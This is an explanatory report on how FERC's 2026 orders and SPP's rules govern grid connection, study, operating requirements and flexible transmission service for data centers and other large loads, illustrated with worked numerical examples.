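LaCerte gave the bluntest warning, writing that FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed to submit adequate proposals and FERC found their tariffs unlawful (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*). LaCerte said FERC had held back from asserting its full authority over transmission. LaCerte was personally ready to play "jurisdictional hardball" but conceded that the federal government generally does not come up with the best solutions. FERC would still have to finish the section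 206 case before it could impose a solution, and the operator's existing tariff would stay in force until then.

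## How a large user would apply and be studied

In its order to PJM, FERC suggested how a grid operator could handle a large user, from the first request to daily operation. PJM could adopt, replace or argue against these suggestions. SPP already has a similar process. Its rules for "High Impact Large Loads" took effect on 15 January 2026, a day after FERC approved them. FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions, Subject to Condition* (2026) gives the fees and technical limits that the PJM order leaves open.

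### Which users count as large

FERC suggests defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts. The customer must also connect to the transmission system at more than 69 kilovolts and not be co-located with a generator.

The 50 MW figure is based more on industry opinion than on any calculation of what the grid can absorb. FERC relied on comments about Wright's proposal. SPP relied on a survey by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), whose participants described loads above 50 MW as large, according to FERC's account of SPP's filing.

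A data center's effect also depends on where it connects. SPP has many 69-kilovolt lines, which carry less power than higher-voltage ones, so it added a second threshold of 10 MW for users that connect at or below that voltage. FERC did not suggest a second, lower threshold to PJM, but said the thresholds should fit PJM's own system.

SPP's definition also covers a large enough increase in demand at an existing site, while FERC's suggested wording mentions only new customers. PJM would need to clarify whether a 100 MW expansion of an existing data center counts.

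### Applications, fees and duplicate requests

The utility, as the transmission customer, would normally file the application. FERC suggests that PJM accept these applications on a rolling basis, at any time of year. PJM's existing queue for power plants handles applications in batches.

Each applicant would submit a non-refundable fee and data on how its facility will use power. To stay in the process, it would then have to meet stricter requirements at each stage, such as development milestones or larger financial commitments. An uncertain project would become more expensive the longer it stayed in line, which gives its developer a reason to drop out early, before engineers design other projects' upgrades around it. FERC did not suggest any amounts.

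SPP's fees and deposits are fairly low. Once a utility asks to connect a large user, SPP sends it a study agreement. The utility has 30 days to return the agreement with a $10,000 non-refundable fee and a $100,000 deposit, or SPP treats the request as withdrawn. SPP asks for another $200,000 if the site needs a more detailed simulation, and the local transmission owner can ask for $25,000 for its own study. SPP and the transmission owner refund whatever they do not spend and bill the utility if the studies cost more.

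FERC found that SPP's deposits would help discourage speculative requests. But even with every study included, a 500 MW data center would deposit only $335,000, or $670 per MW, while SPP's fast process for new power plants requires a security deposit of $8,000 per MW. A developer comparing five sites could probably afford to apply for all of them, so the commitments that grow over time are likely to deter more speculation than the initial deposits.

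FERC also suggests that applicants tell PJM about any similar request already pending for the same data center. ERCOT has proposed a comparable rule in Texas. Disclosure would help planners avoid counting the same demand twice, though developers could still apply in several places. The utility filing a request may not know what the developer has asked of other utilities, so it would have to ask the developer.

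### What the study tests

FERC worries that PJM and the transmission owners may treat a data center like any other load and miss risks from its behavior, such as sudden changes in demand. It also wants the study to reflect that a user willing to limit its demand may need fewer upgrades.

SPP first puts the request through the ordinary study for new demand, then does a broader study. In the broader study, SPP does the usual check for overloaded lines and poor voltage, and also analyzes the currents that would flow during a short circuit, which the circuit breakers must be able to interrupt.

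If SPP finds that the data center would weaken the system, it also runs an electromagnetic transient study. This simulates voltage and current in very short time steps to show how the data center's power electronics would react in the first thousandths of a second after a disturbance. It can show, for example, whether the data center would stay connected or set off damaging oscillations.

The accuracy of these simulations depends on the information planners have about the equipment. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), an alert to the power industry, recommends that planners collect each facility's highest and lowest demand by season, the split between computers and cooling, how quickly demand can change, and the settings of its backup power and protective equipment. It also recommends that they ask what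 the facility is for and review their studies if its use changes significantly, for instance from cryptocurrency mining to AI training.

### Faster alternatives to new lines

FERC wants the study to look for quicker ways to get more capacity from the existing grid, and it lists nine "alternative transmission technologies". Advanced conductors carry more current than ordinary wire, so a utility can increase a line's capacity without building a new route. Power flow control devices shift electricity from overloaded lines to lines with spare capacity. Dynamic line ratings let operators calculate a line's limit from the actual weather, because wind and cold air cool the wire and let it carry more. Several of the others steady the voltage.

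Two coalitions that promote this equipment told FERC that the equipment can often add capacity within one to three years. They benefit from a low estimate, but even a three-year wait would suit a data center much better than waiting for a new line to be planned and built.

Under FERC's outline, planners would have to evaluate these technologies in every study, even if the customer did not ask. If they chose a conventional upgrade, they would have to explain in the study report why the alternatives would not work or would not be cheaper or faster. FERC stressed that it was not requiring anyone to use the technologies. It did not say what should happen if a device would be faster than a new line but more expensive. The planner could not reject the device on the grounds FERC listed, but would not have to install it.

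Some of the technologies are a poor fit for a user with steady demand. Dynamic ratings add the least line capacity on the hottest, stillest afternoon of the year, and a data center that runs day and night needs enough capacity then too. Advanced conductors help at any hour. FERC also sees the comparison as a way to keep other customers' bills down. SPP is not a model here, because FERC found the same gap in its tariff.

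### Whether 60 to 90 days is realistic

FERC thinks the studies should take no more than 60 to 90 calendar days. At the end, the utility would get a report listing the equipment and network upgrades that the data center needs, with a non-binding estimate of the cost and construction time. That time does not include building the upgrades, which can take years.

FERC took the range from comments on Wright's proposal. Supporters of 60 days included Constellation and the data center developer Tract. PJM, SPP and a group of industrial power users, among others, either pointed to SPP's 90-day limit or supported one of that length. Since PJM and SPP would have to meet the deadline, their comments make 90 days look more realistic than 60.

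FERC did not cite any record of completed studies. SPP's process had been in effect for only five months when FERC issued the June orders, and an application that was complete on the first day would have led to a report in mid-April. A solar industry group had asked SPP to report regularly on how well the process worked, but SPP said this was unnecessary because it already monitors all its services. In June, SPP's rule therefore showed only that a grid operator expected to finish studies in 90 days.

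SPP's 90-day deadline is also somewhat flexible. According to FERC, the 90 days start only when SPP has the signed agreement, the deposit and the technical data. If SPP cannot finish in time, it tells the customer and the transmission owner how much longer it needs. The deadline applies to SPP's main study, and FERC's order gives no separate deadline for the electromagnetic study. In the PJM order, FERC at one point counts the 60 to 90 days from receipt of the request, which could leave less time to deal with missing data.

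The number of requests could also be a problem. SPP told FERC that its new studies take significantly more time and computing power than ordinary ones. RTO Insider's *FERC Approves SPP's New Provisional Load Process* (2026) put large users' requests in SPP at 26 GW, including about 9 GW from data centers. The 26 GW would require 52 studies if every project were 500 MW, and more if the projects were smaller. SPP also suspected that slow studies were driving customers away. Annual requests from users above 100 MW had fallen from nearly 11 GW in 2022 to about 6 GW in 2024.

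In PJM, every transmission owner might have to meet the limit, including those without written rules for large users. With rolling applications, engineers would have to guess which nearby projects will go ahead, and might have to redo a finished study if one withdraws.

Ninety days seems feasible for a complete application to connect at a strong point on the grid. Sixty days looks optimistic for a site that needs an electromagnetic study, especially if the developer has not yet chosen the equipment that engineers need to model.

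### When data centers drop off the grid together

A data center can pass its study and still cause problems on the grid once it is running. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning protection device failed on a 230-kilovolt line in the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that covers most of eastern North America. According to NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published in January 2025, automatic controls switched the line off and then tried several times to switch it back on, which is normal because many faults clear by themselves. This fault did not clear, and the voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds, for less than a tenth of a second each time.

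About 1,500 MW of data center demand left the grid because the data centers' own equipment, not the utility, switched them to backup power to protect their computers. Data centers with battery systems typically return to the grid soon after the voltage recovers, but some had a control that counts voltage dips. After three dips within a minute, this control typically moves the whole load to backup power and keeps it there until someone reconnects it by hand. The first three dips came within 16 seconds, and at the third, about 1,260 MW dropped off and stayed off for hours.

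Grid operators have long planned for the sudden loss of a big power plant, but not for a loss of demand on this scale. When demand disappears, power plants briefly produce too much electricity, and frequency and voltage rise. Neither reached a dangerous level that evening, though operators had to switch off some equipment to bring the voltage down. NERC (2026) later acknowledged that planning studies had not predicted such losses. The event therefore supports FERC's case for better studies as well as for operating rules.

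A much larger event came on the morning of 22 July 2026, a month after the June orders. *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026) reported that sensors as far away as Chicago detected the disturbance, which was centered on northern Virginia. *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) put the lost demand at 3.8 GW, nearly the output of four large reactors. PJM called it the largest such event in its history and began considering standards to keep data centers connected during disturbances.

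The local utility, Dominion, said a line in Ashburn developed a fault and automatically went out of service. PJM reported no effect on the reliability of the wider system. Both statements appear in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a Power Magazine commentary by Shalin Savalia, who designs power systems for data centers at Amazon Web Services. Savalia blames a lack of coordination. Data center companies chose cautious settings when the industry was too small to affect the grid, then copied the same designs from campus to campus, so thousands of devices now react to a fault in the same way. Savalia also wants utilities to publish how their lines switch back on after a fault, so that data center engineers can plan for the sequence.

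### Operating requirements

FERC is concerned that PJM's tariff does not give PJM enough information about large users, or enough control over them, once they are running. FERC asked PJM whether the tariff is lawful without requirements like those in the table. SPP already applies a version of each requirement.

| Requirement | Purpose | SPP's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Demand forecasts | Help the operator schedule enough power plants | A forecast for every hour |
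| Telemetry | Shows how much power the site is using now | Data in real time |
| High-speed monitoring | Records changes too fast for ordinary control systems | The transmission owner installs the device and the transmission customer pays |
| Remote disconnection | Lets the operator cut off the site if the grid is in danger | The transmission operator must have access to the switch |
| Ramp limit | Gives power plants time to follow changes in demand | No more than 20 MW per minute, up or down, unless otherwise directed |
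| Ride-through | Keeps the site connected during brief disturbances | Voltage and frequency guidelines in a document outside the tariff |

A 500 MW data center limited to 20 MW per minute would need 25 minutes to go from zero to full power. Computing work can start or stop much faster, so the developer may need batteries or software to smooth the changes. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) describes drops and swings in demand that happen within seconds and leave operators little or no time to respond. A ramp limit also helps when data centers return from backup power, but it applies to each site, so ten sites returning together could still add 200 MW per minute.

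Remote disconnection would be for emergencies, and PJM would have to state when it could disconnect a user. This is separate from the optional services that connect users faster if they agree to limit their demand.

Ride-through may be the hardest requirement to meet, because it means letting more of a grid disturbance into the building than designers now allow. Savalia writes in Power Magazine that some data centers need only new settings, while others need changes to the manufacturer's software or a redesign that takes years. Some existing equipment cannot meet the requirement.

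FERC suggests making the rules enforceable by putting standard terms in the service agreement between PJM and its transmission customer, which is usually the utility. The customer would then have to pass those terms on to the data center.

These rules would do little about data centers already running. SPP exempts existing users unless they expand enough to meet its definition. SPP's market monitor argued that the rules should apply immediately to all users of that size, or that SPP should at least plan to include existing ones soon. FERC's suggested definition for PJM also covers only new customers. PJM could adopt everything FERC outlined and still face the same risk from the sites that dropped off the grid in July 2026.

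### NERC's own work on large loads

NERC's standards could close that gap, because they do not depend on a new request for transmission service. NERC began with recommendations in September 2025, after a series of unexpected losses of demand. It concluded from the responses that utilities and grid operators generally lacked adequate procedures for data centers and other computing loads.

On 4 May 2026 NERC issued a Level 3 alert, only the third in its 58-year history, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed "Computational Load Entity" Criteria Posted for Comments*. The alert contains seven "essential actions", including better models, tests before a data center opens, fault recorders and direct communication between data centers and grid operators. Recipients had to report on their progress by 3 August, but NERC cannot penalize them for not taking the actions.

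On 16 July, FERC ordered NERC to file new or revised binding standards for computing loads by 31 December 2026 and, by 1 March 2027, criteria for which companies must register, according to Power Magazine. NERC's standards bind only registered companies, and its May alert went to utilities and grid operators, not to data center owners.

NERC's draft criteria would cover sites of 20 MW or more that connect at 60 kilovolts or above and have at least 1 MW of computing equipment. A 30 MW data center could therefore have to follow NERC's standards even though it is too small for the study process FERC outlined for PJM.

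## Faster service for users that can cut their demand

Utilities size transmission lines for peak demand, which in most regions comes on hot summer afternoons or very cold winter mornings, so the lines have spare capacity for much of the rest of the year. A utility that needs slightly more capacity still has to install a whole transformer or build a whole line. A data center that agreed to draw less power during peak hours might need fewer upgrades, or could open before they are finished.

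Customers on PJM's ordinary network service may draw power at any time, so PJM plans for their full demand regardless of any such agreement. In December 2025 FERC found that this could lead to costly and unnecessary construction, and it ordered PJM to create three alternatives to this service for co-located users. The *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026), issued on 18 June, contains the terms FERC has settled so far.

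In its show cause order of the same day, FERC proposed the same three services for flexible large loads, which connect to the grid in the ordinary way but are able and willing to limit the power they draw. The proposal is a preliminary finding, and PJM can still argue that its tariff is lawful without the services. No data center, co-located or not, has to accept cuts under these provisions. It can stay with ordinary network service and wait for the upgrades.

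### The three services in PJM

The table gives the terms for co-located users. FERC has not yet set any for flexible large loads.

| | Interim non-firm service | Firm contract demand service | Non-firm contract demand service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Until the network upgrades are finished, then ordinary network service | Permanent, with a minimum term of one year | Permanent |
| What the user gets | As much power as PJM can reliably deliver in the meantime | A fixed number of megawatts | Up to a fixed number of megawatts, when the grid has room |
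| When PJM can cut it | Before any firm user, if lines or power plants fall short | Only on the same terms as network service | Before any firm user, if lines or power plants fall short |
| Transmission charge | The full network rate | A rate based on the network rate, for the contracted amount | Less than the firm rate, for the amount reserved |
| Does PJM buy generating capacity for the user? | No | Yes, for the contracted amount | No |

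The data center must have a meter separate from its power plant's and be able to limit how much power it takes from the grid. In June FERC also opened the services to customers with their own generators behind the meter. The eligible customer, usually the local utility, has to choose the service. FERC requires PJM to offer all three services but does not require utilities to pass them on, so a data center that cannot buy transmission itself needs its utility's cooperation.

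Interim service is for a data center that eventually wants ordinary network service. PJM uses studies to decide how much it can supply before the upgrades are ready, and FERC gave PJM more freedom over these studies than over the others because the arrangement is temporary. The data center pays the full network rate for an inferior service but avoids charges for generating capacity.

If a co-located power plant has committed its capacity to the PJM region, the data center beside it cannot use that plant when PJM cuts the data center's interim service, because PJM needs the plant for other customers. The data center can keep using a new plant that has no interconnection service yet, or only provisional service. Enchanted Rock, which supplies on-site generators, had objected that a data center could pay for a plant and then see PJM use it for other customers in an emergency.

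Firm contract demand suits a data center that needs a guaranteed supply from the grid for only part of its demand. One that uses 500 MW and gets 400 MW from its own plant might contract for 100 MW. FERC told PJM to study these requests in the same groups, or clusters, as new requests for network service. PJM studies new power plants in those clusters too, so this option could reduce the upgrades a data center needs without speeding up its study.

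A customer must also give 42 months' notice to end the service, and for five years it cannot move any of the contracted amount to the non-firm version. PJM buys generating capacity years in advance, so if a data center could switch whenever capacity looked expensive, other customers would have to pay for that capacity. A data center that expects to grow can reserve its final demand at the start or file a new request for each increase.

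FERC and PJM disagreed most about non-firm contract demand. PJM wanted to supply it only when the co-located plant was out of service. It also wanted each user to reserve enough combined firm and non-firm service to cover its entire demand. Two clean energy trade groups, Advanced Energy United and the Solar Energy Industries Association, pointed out that a solar or wind plant can fall short of a data center's needs without being out of service.

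FERC rejected both restrictions. A data center may reserve any amount and ask for it on an everyday basis. It may also reserve none and rely entirely on its own power plant, but then it has no right to draw power from the grid.

PJM warned that non-firm users would pull large amounts of power over lines not designed to serve them, pushing equipment close to its limits. FERC called this speculative because PJM can refuse a request when the grid has no room. If PJM turns out to be right, it can keep a larger safety margin when it considers requests, or propose changing the order of cuts.

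### What users pay and who benefits

The transmission owners had asked to charge up to the firm rate for non-firm service and to consider discounts later. FERC told them to propose a lower maximum or non-discriminatory discounts now. A user that PJM can cut off first should not pay the same as one with guaranteed service, and whatever it pays reduces the bill for firm customers.

The Northern Virginia Electric Cooperative complained that a data center in an uncrowded area could pay a low price and face hardly any cuts. FERC replied that this was the purpose, since a low price should attract data centers to places where firm customers are already paying for unused capacity. The cooperative also feared that users would switch to firm service once the area filled up, but those users would first have to undergo a study and wait for any upgrades.

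All three kinds of user pay for regulation service and black start service based on their full demand, however little they take from the grid. Regulation service corrects small, moment-to-moment imbalances between supply and demand, and black start service restarts the grid after a blackout. Charging them this way addresses one of the utilities' objections to the Susquehanna arrangement.

FERC left some complaints about free use of the grid unresolved. According to National Law Review, it found too little evidence to justify a further charge on users that reserve little or no transmission but still depend on the grid to keep their equipment synchronized. In a concurrence, Chang (2026) said costs could shift to other customers and was ready to consider new filings or complaints if they did.

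### How PJM can be sure that a user will cut its demand

FERC requires every user of the three services to have equipment that holds its withdrawals to the agreed level, so that grid planners can count on the promised cuts. PJM wanted to exempt firm contract demand from this requirement and rely on penalties instead, but FERC refused.

The equipment may include a special protection scheme, which automatically disconnects load or takes another preset action when it detects a particular problem on the grid. Any such scheme needs a complete duplicate, so that one keeps working if the other fails or is down for maintenance. The data center's side can propose its own design, but PJM and the transmission owner must approve it, and the eligible customer pays for the studies.

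PJM argued that fines alone would not be enough, because many data centers could afford to pay them and keep running. FERC agreed and set three kinds of penalty:

- If a user ignores an instruction to cut its demand for the second time, PJM ends that service agreement. PJM had wanted to disqualify the customer after one failure, including for its other sites.
- If the control equipment malfunctions once, PJM suspends service for up to 120 days while it investigates. After a second malfunction it ends the agreement.
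- If a user draws more than it has reserved, it pays twice the firm contract demand rate. An excess during a single five-minute interval counts for the whole hour, and repeated violations bring additional daily, weekly, monthly and annual charges.

A data center that loses its agreement can still get ordinary network service, but only after any necessary upgrades are complete. Two equipment failures could therefore leave it without grid supply for years. A group of co-location developers warned that the risk of stranding an investment would deter companies. FERC replied that a company unwilling to take the risk can choose network service from the start.

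### SPP's conditional service

SPP has already gone further than PJM for data centers that connect in the ordinary way. On 5 June 2026, FERC accepted SPP's Conditional High Impact Large Load Service. A new data center large enough for SPP's 90-day study can use this service without a power plant next door.

SPP normally requires transmission customers to have arranged enough generation to serve their load, and Utility Dive reported that the necessary grid upgrades can take years. Under the conditional service, SPP uses available transmission capacity to supply the data center in the meantime, and can cut off that supply when the grid is congested or in an emergency. Natasha Henderson, who directs SPP's work on making better use of the grid, described the motive for its large-load changes as "speed to reliable power".

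The service lasts at most seven years, to give users a reason to secure a permanent supply. Users can take it while they wait for new power plants as well as for transmission. PJM's interim service, by contrast, ends when the network upgrades are done, because FERC refused to let PJM keep users on it until the region had enough generation.

SPP is also more lenient with users that draw more than they reserved. It penalizes them but does not suspend or expel them. Constellation asked FERC to adopt this approach in PJM, and FERC replied that regions may have different rules. SPP is separately developing a Price Adaptive Load Service for large users that are willing to be curtailed.

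### A hypothetical 500 MW site

Suppose a 500 MW data center is ready to open, but the local grid can carry only 300 MW to it at peak times until a new line is finished in three years. Assume that the services are available to it, that it would run at full power all year, and that peak times total 100 hours a year.

With ordinary network service, the utility might connect the site at 300 MW and hold it there for three years. Each year, the data center would go without 200 MW in all 8,760 hours, a total of about 1.75 million megawatt-hours, or 40 percent of what it could use.

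With interim service, it could draw 500 MW in most hours and drop to 300 MW in the 100 hours when the local lines were crowded. It would lose 20,000 megawatt-hours a year, less than 0.5% of its use. Until the new line opened, none of its supply would be firm. If the region ran short of generation, PJM could cut it below 300 MW, even if the local lines had room. When the line opened, it would switch automatically to network service for the full 500 MW.

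The data center could instead contract for 300 MW of firm service and 200 MW of non-firm service. The firm 300 MW would be as well protected as any network customer's supply. If the data center could accept occasional cuts to the other 200 MW, the new line might not be needed. But if it later wanted all 500 MW to be firm, it would have to apply again and wait for the line.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of 100 crowded hours a year. If the grid were crowded for 1,000 hours, the loss would be 200,000 megawatt-hours, or 4.6 percent, still far less than the loss from waiting. Long or unpredictable cuts could do more damage than the percentage indicates, because a data center may have promised its customers continuous service.

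### Can data centers cut their demand on request?

FERC's case for flexible large loads relies mainly on comments from companies and advocacy groups on Wright's proposal. They told FERC that some large users can quickly and verifiably change their consumption in response to grid conditions or prices. Some of these companies sell that ability, including Emerald AI, which makes software that adjusts the power use of AI computing, and Verrus, which designs data centers around flexible demand. In proposing the services, FERC cited no field trials or operating records to show how much a typical data center can cut its demand, for how long or how often.

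The mass disconnections of July 2024 and July 2026 show that data centers can stop drawing from the grid quickly and on a large scale, but not that they can do so on request. The new services require users to cut demand by a known amount when the operator asks, and then to restore it in an orderly way.

A data center can meet a request to cut its demand in two main ways, by computing less or by running on batteries or generators on site. Pausing AI model training is easier than interrupting a service that people are using. PJM told FERC that it must be able to cut non-firm users with little or no notice, so a data center that needs ten minutes to wind down its work would probably need batteries to cover that time.

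Doing less computing leaves expensive chips idle, so a company that has spent billions of dollars on them may prefer to wait for firm service or build somewhere else. In the hypothetical case, though, waiting would idle far more chips than the cuts would. Accepting the cuts is less attractive for a company that could get firm service elsewhere just as soon.

Backup generators can keep chips running during cuts, but many burn diesel and pollute the air. FERC's conditions limit how much power a user takes from the grid but let the user choose how to replace it. If the 500 MW site ran generators through all its cuts, they would have to produce 20,000 megawatt-hours a year. Air permits often limit how long backup generators can run, so a developer may need to use batteries or cleaner generators, or reduce computing, to keep its promise.

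### What nobody can predict yet

PJM's market monitor thinks permanent non-firm service cannot work. It argues that power plants break down or need maintenance often enough that co-located data centers would need the grid regularly, and that the system would become unmanageable if many of them used non-firm service. The monitor wants all users to pay for full network service. FERC dismissed the objection as too late, but added that frequent cuts in power would not make the service a failure. Users that do not want them can buy firm service.

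The decision is difficult for developers because they have to make it before they know how often PJM would cut them off. The two clean energy groups asked for estimates, based on past conditions, of how often cuts would happen in each part of the region and how long they would last. They warned that companies would otherwise default to network service. FERC required PJM to put the order in which it would cut service in its tariff, but let it keep the detailed triggers in its manuals and individual contracts so that operators have flexibility in emergencies.

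PJM will have to publish an annual report on the services. FERC suggested that it include how often and how deeply PJM cut service to non-firm users in each zone, and how often it turned down their reservations. The report should help later applicants, but the first ones will have to sign up without it.

Grid planners also face uncertainty. They can leave out upgrades for a data center that accepts cuts, but it may later ask for firm service, and the upgrades would then take as long as they would have at the start. Several such requests in one area could bring back the delays that the services were meant to avoid.

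### When the services could begin

PJM proposed to start all three services on 1 June 2029. It had already fixed the demand forecasts for its earlier capacity auctions, and its software cannot distinguish between types of transmission service because all its load now takes network service. PJM also expected few of the data centers and power plants involved to be ready before then.

Power plant owners and data center developers found this far too slow. Constellation wanted the interim terms in effect by 1 October 2026. PJM planned to start a separate scheme in July 2027 for cutting some new loads during generation shortages, and Constellation doubted that the interim service needed two years longer. Vistra argued that PJM needs no new software for a user that reserves zero megawatts, since there is nothing to cut. Other developers pointed to ERCOT, which aims to have a system for controllable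 loads in 2027.

FERC found that PJM had not justified the 2029 date, especially for the two non-firm services, which do not involve buying generating capacity. It told PJM to reconsider the date and explain by 17 August 2026 whether some services could start sooner. Flexible large loads without a power plant next door have no start date, because FERC has not yet decided whether PJM must serve them this way.

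## Faster connection for users that bring new generation

Some developers would rather bring a new power plant than promise to cut their demand. A plant close to the data center adds supply and may reduce the need for new lines. But the plant also needs approval to connect to the grid, which can take longer than building the data center. In June FERC made a preliminary finding that PJM's tariff appears unlawful because it has no connection process for plants that limit their output to serve a large user nearby. FERC suggested three ways to fix this. PJM can propose one of them, propose something else or defend its tariff. Bringing a plant would be optional for data centers.

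### Why new power plants wait

When a plant applies to connect, planners simulate where its electricity would flow and which lines it would overload. Grid operators usually study plants in groups. SPP's ordinary process has two rounds of impact studies and then a facilities study, and PJM's has three rounds of impact studies. After each SPP impact study, developers see the results and decide whether to put up more money or leave. When one leaves, the others may need different upgrades, and planners may have to redo the studies.

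The groups can be large. SPP posted the first results for its 2024 group in March 2026, covering 260 projects with 66.5 GW of capacity, according to Interconnection.fyi's *SPP's Unprecedented Study Cycle* (2026). SPP assigned these projects $30.2 billion of network upgrades, with a median of $375 per kilowatt. At that rate, the developer of a 400 MW plant would owe $150 million on top of the construction cost. The figures will change as developers withdraw.

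SPP designed its ordinary process to take 12 months, but old requests have lingered for years. SPP announced in *Southwest Power Pool reaches milestone in acceleration of generation interconnection requests* (2025) that it had completed its plan to clear the backlog. Yet its figures for the first quarter of 2026 listed a group of requests from 2018 as active or pending, perhaps because some projects had finished their main studies but not the later steps. PJM has special rules for requests dating back to April 2018 that still had no connection agreement in July 2023.

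Planners can also overestimate the upgrades a plant needs if they leave nearby demand out of their model. The developer Eolian told FERC that this happened to one of its projects in PJM. Eolian said the study left out demand growth that planners should have expected, so the project faced expensive upgrades and was canceled. It said the project could have reliably served new users next door.

### How a nearby user can shorten the study

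If a new plant sends 350 MW into a substation and a data center takes 350 MW from the same one, the rest of the grid carries almost the same power as before. But if planners study the two separately, they have to find a path for the plant's 350 MW to reach customers elsewhere and another for 350 MW to reach the data center from other plants.

FERC calls a user "electrically proximate" to a plant if the two are close enough to affect the wider grid almost as if they shared a substation. Its example is a user and a plant that are two substations apart. Planners still have to study the local effects, because the lines between the two have to carry the power. But if the plant's output matches the user's demand, planners can skip most of the wider analysis, and the plant may need fewer upgrades.

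FERC said PJM could tailor the definition to its own system, possibly by requiring the plant to be closer. Distance in miles is a poor guide, since two nearby sites on opposite sides of an overloaded line can affect the grid in very different ways.

The shorter study applies to the plant. The data center still needs its own study and transmission service, because the plant will sometimes be out of order.

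### FERC's three suggestions

The suggestions differ mainly in where the plant and the data center connect and what they may send to the grid. PJM could adopt more than one.

| Suggestion | Location | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched output | A large user near the plant or co-located with it | The plant's output cannot exceed the user's forecast demand for that hour | Interim |
| Shared connection | A new plant and a new user at an existing plant's connection | The whole site cannot send out more than the existing plant's agreement allows | Interim or permanent |
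| No injection | A new plant and a new co-located user at one new connection | The site sends nothing to the grid | Interim or permanent |

FERC thinks the matched-output service for a nearby user should last only until the plant gets ordinary connection service. The service could be permanent for a co-located user if no power reaches the grid. The process would cover co-located users with peak demand of 50 MW or more.

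The shared connection resembles a proposal that Constellation made on 5 June, less than two weeks before the orders. Constellation argued that planners had already studied its existing plants' connections and that the necessary upgrades were in place, so a new plant and user could start sooner at those sites. Constellation owns many such plants and would benefit from this option.

For example, a developer might add a 400 MW plant and a 350 MW data center behind the connection of an existing plant that has the right to send 1,000 MW to the grid. At full power, the two plants would produce 1,400 MW and the data center would use 350 MW, leaving 1,050 MW. The site's control equipment would have to hold back 50 MW to stay within the 1,000 MW limit.

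The no-injection option is simpler for the grid operator, which doesn't have to make room on the grid for the new plant's power. FERC cited comments from MISO and its transmission owners in support of the option. But the plant's owner cannot sell surplus power, which makes the option less attractive if the data center opens in stages and uses little power at first.

### SPP's process for paired plants

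SPP already has a matched-output service, the High Impact Large Load Generation Assessment. FERC approved it in January 2026 together with SPP's study process for large users. The assessment is optional and accepts applications at any time.

The plant must connect within two substations of the data center, or within one if it connects to a 765-kilovolt line, the highest voltage in use on the US grid. One plant can serve several large users if the arrangement involves at most five substations, with no more than two existing line segments between each. SPP set these limits to keep the plant's effects local.

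A developer that asks to inject the full output of a 400 MW plant would pay a $20,000 application fee, a $250,000 study deposit and $3.2 million in security. The fee and security are twice what SPP requires in its ordinary process. The developer would also have to control the site and show progress, for example by applying for a land use permit.

SPP takes 15 days to check an application, 90 days to study it and up to 45 days to negotiate the agreement. That adds up to the 150 days FERC gives for the whole process, although correcting an incomplete application or signing the final documents could add time. The developer must also have signed the agreement for the data center's own 90-day study, so the two studies can run at about the same time.

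The connection agreement expires five years after the plant starts operating. To stay connected after that, the plant has to go through SPP's ordinary process, and its owner could then face upgrade costs that the faster study did not cover. A lender financing a plant for 20 or 30 years would have to consider what happens after year five.

A plant that applied to SPP's 150-day process on the first day, 15 January, could have finished on 14 June, four days before FERC issued its orders. When FERC pointed PJM to SPP's process, it cited its approval of the rules but gave no number of applications, finished studies or connected plants. Commissioner Rosner wrote in a concurrence to the January order that the process would take less than half the usual time, but he was comparing schedules rather than results.

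### A hypothetical 400 MW plant

Suppose a data center in SPP's region has a peak demand of 400 MW, and its developer builds a 400 MW gas plant two substations away. If the data center is forecast to use 350 MW in the hour starting at 3 p.m., SPP limits the plant to 350 MW for that hour, and the other 50 MW stays idle. Because the limit is based on the forecast rather than actual use, some power can still flow to or from the wider grid. The table leaves out small line losses.

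| What happens during the hour | Plant output | Data center use | Effect on the wider grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast is right | 350 MW | 350 MW | None |
| The data center uses less | 350 MW | 320 MW | Receives 30 MW |
| The data center uses more | 350 MW | 370 MW | Supplies 20 MW |
| The plant trips | 0 MW | 350 MW | Supplies 350 MW, if the data center stays connected |
| The data center trips | 350 MW at first | 0 MW | Receives 350 MW until the plant cuts its output |

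SPP can let the plant exceed the limit in an emergency, so the idle 50 MW could help other customers when the grid is short of power.

A developer could misuse the rule by forecasting too much demand. If it forecast 400 MW for an hour in which it expected to use 350 MW, the plant could send the extra 50 MW to the grid. SPP's market monitor supported the process but worried that large users had too little incentive to submit accurate forecasts. The monitor was mainly concerned about scheduling enough power plants, but accuracy matters even more when the forecast also sets a plant's limit.

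The last two rows show why the local study must cover more than normal operation. A sudden loss of 350 MW from either the data center or its paired plant affects the wider grid within seconds. A grid fault like those of July 2024 and July 2026 could disconnect the data center while the plant kept running.

### What happens when the plant trips

Exelon and AEP raised the need for backup power in the Susquehanna case. A connection agreement covers only the plant's right to put power onto the grid, so it does not determine who provides that backup. In SPP, the developer must arrange transmission service separately, even to deliver the plant's own output to the data center. The developer can start with short-term or non-firm service, but long-term firm service requires another study.

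If the hypothetical data center had firm service for 350 MW when the plant tripped, it could keep running on power from the grid. With non-firm service, it could do so only if the grid had spare capacity. So a developer that wants fully reliable backup from the grid may still have to wait for the upgrades it hoped to avoid.

Some developers will build extra generation instead. Enchanted Rock told FERC that large users often want power available between 99.9 and 99.999 percent of the time, which allows about nine hours of interruption a year at the lower level and five minutes at the higher. Meeting those levels requires much more on-site capacity than the data center's peak demand. A data center that relied on one 400 MW turbine would have no power whenever the turbine was out, but with forty 10 MW generators it could lose one and still have 390 MW.

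SPP's rules cap the plant's accredited capacity, the amount SPP counts on at times of high demand, at 125 percent of the data center's requested demand, though SPP's required reserve margin can raise the cap. Enchanted Rock asked for 150 percent but withdrew the request after SPP explained that developers can build as many spare generators as they like. The cap applies to what SPP studies for the grid, not to backup equipment.

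### Why a data center needs a contract for 0 MW

In its December 2025 ruling on PJM, FERC required the eligible customer to take transmission service for a co-located data center even if the data center plans never to draw power from the grid and the amount of service is 0 MW.

Under the contract, the data center must use its own backup or shut down if the plant trips. It is also subject to the same penalties, regulation charges, and black start charges as other co-located users.

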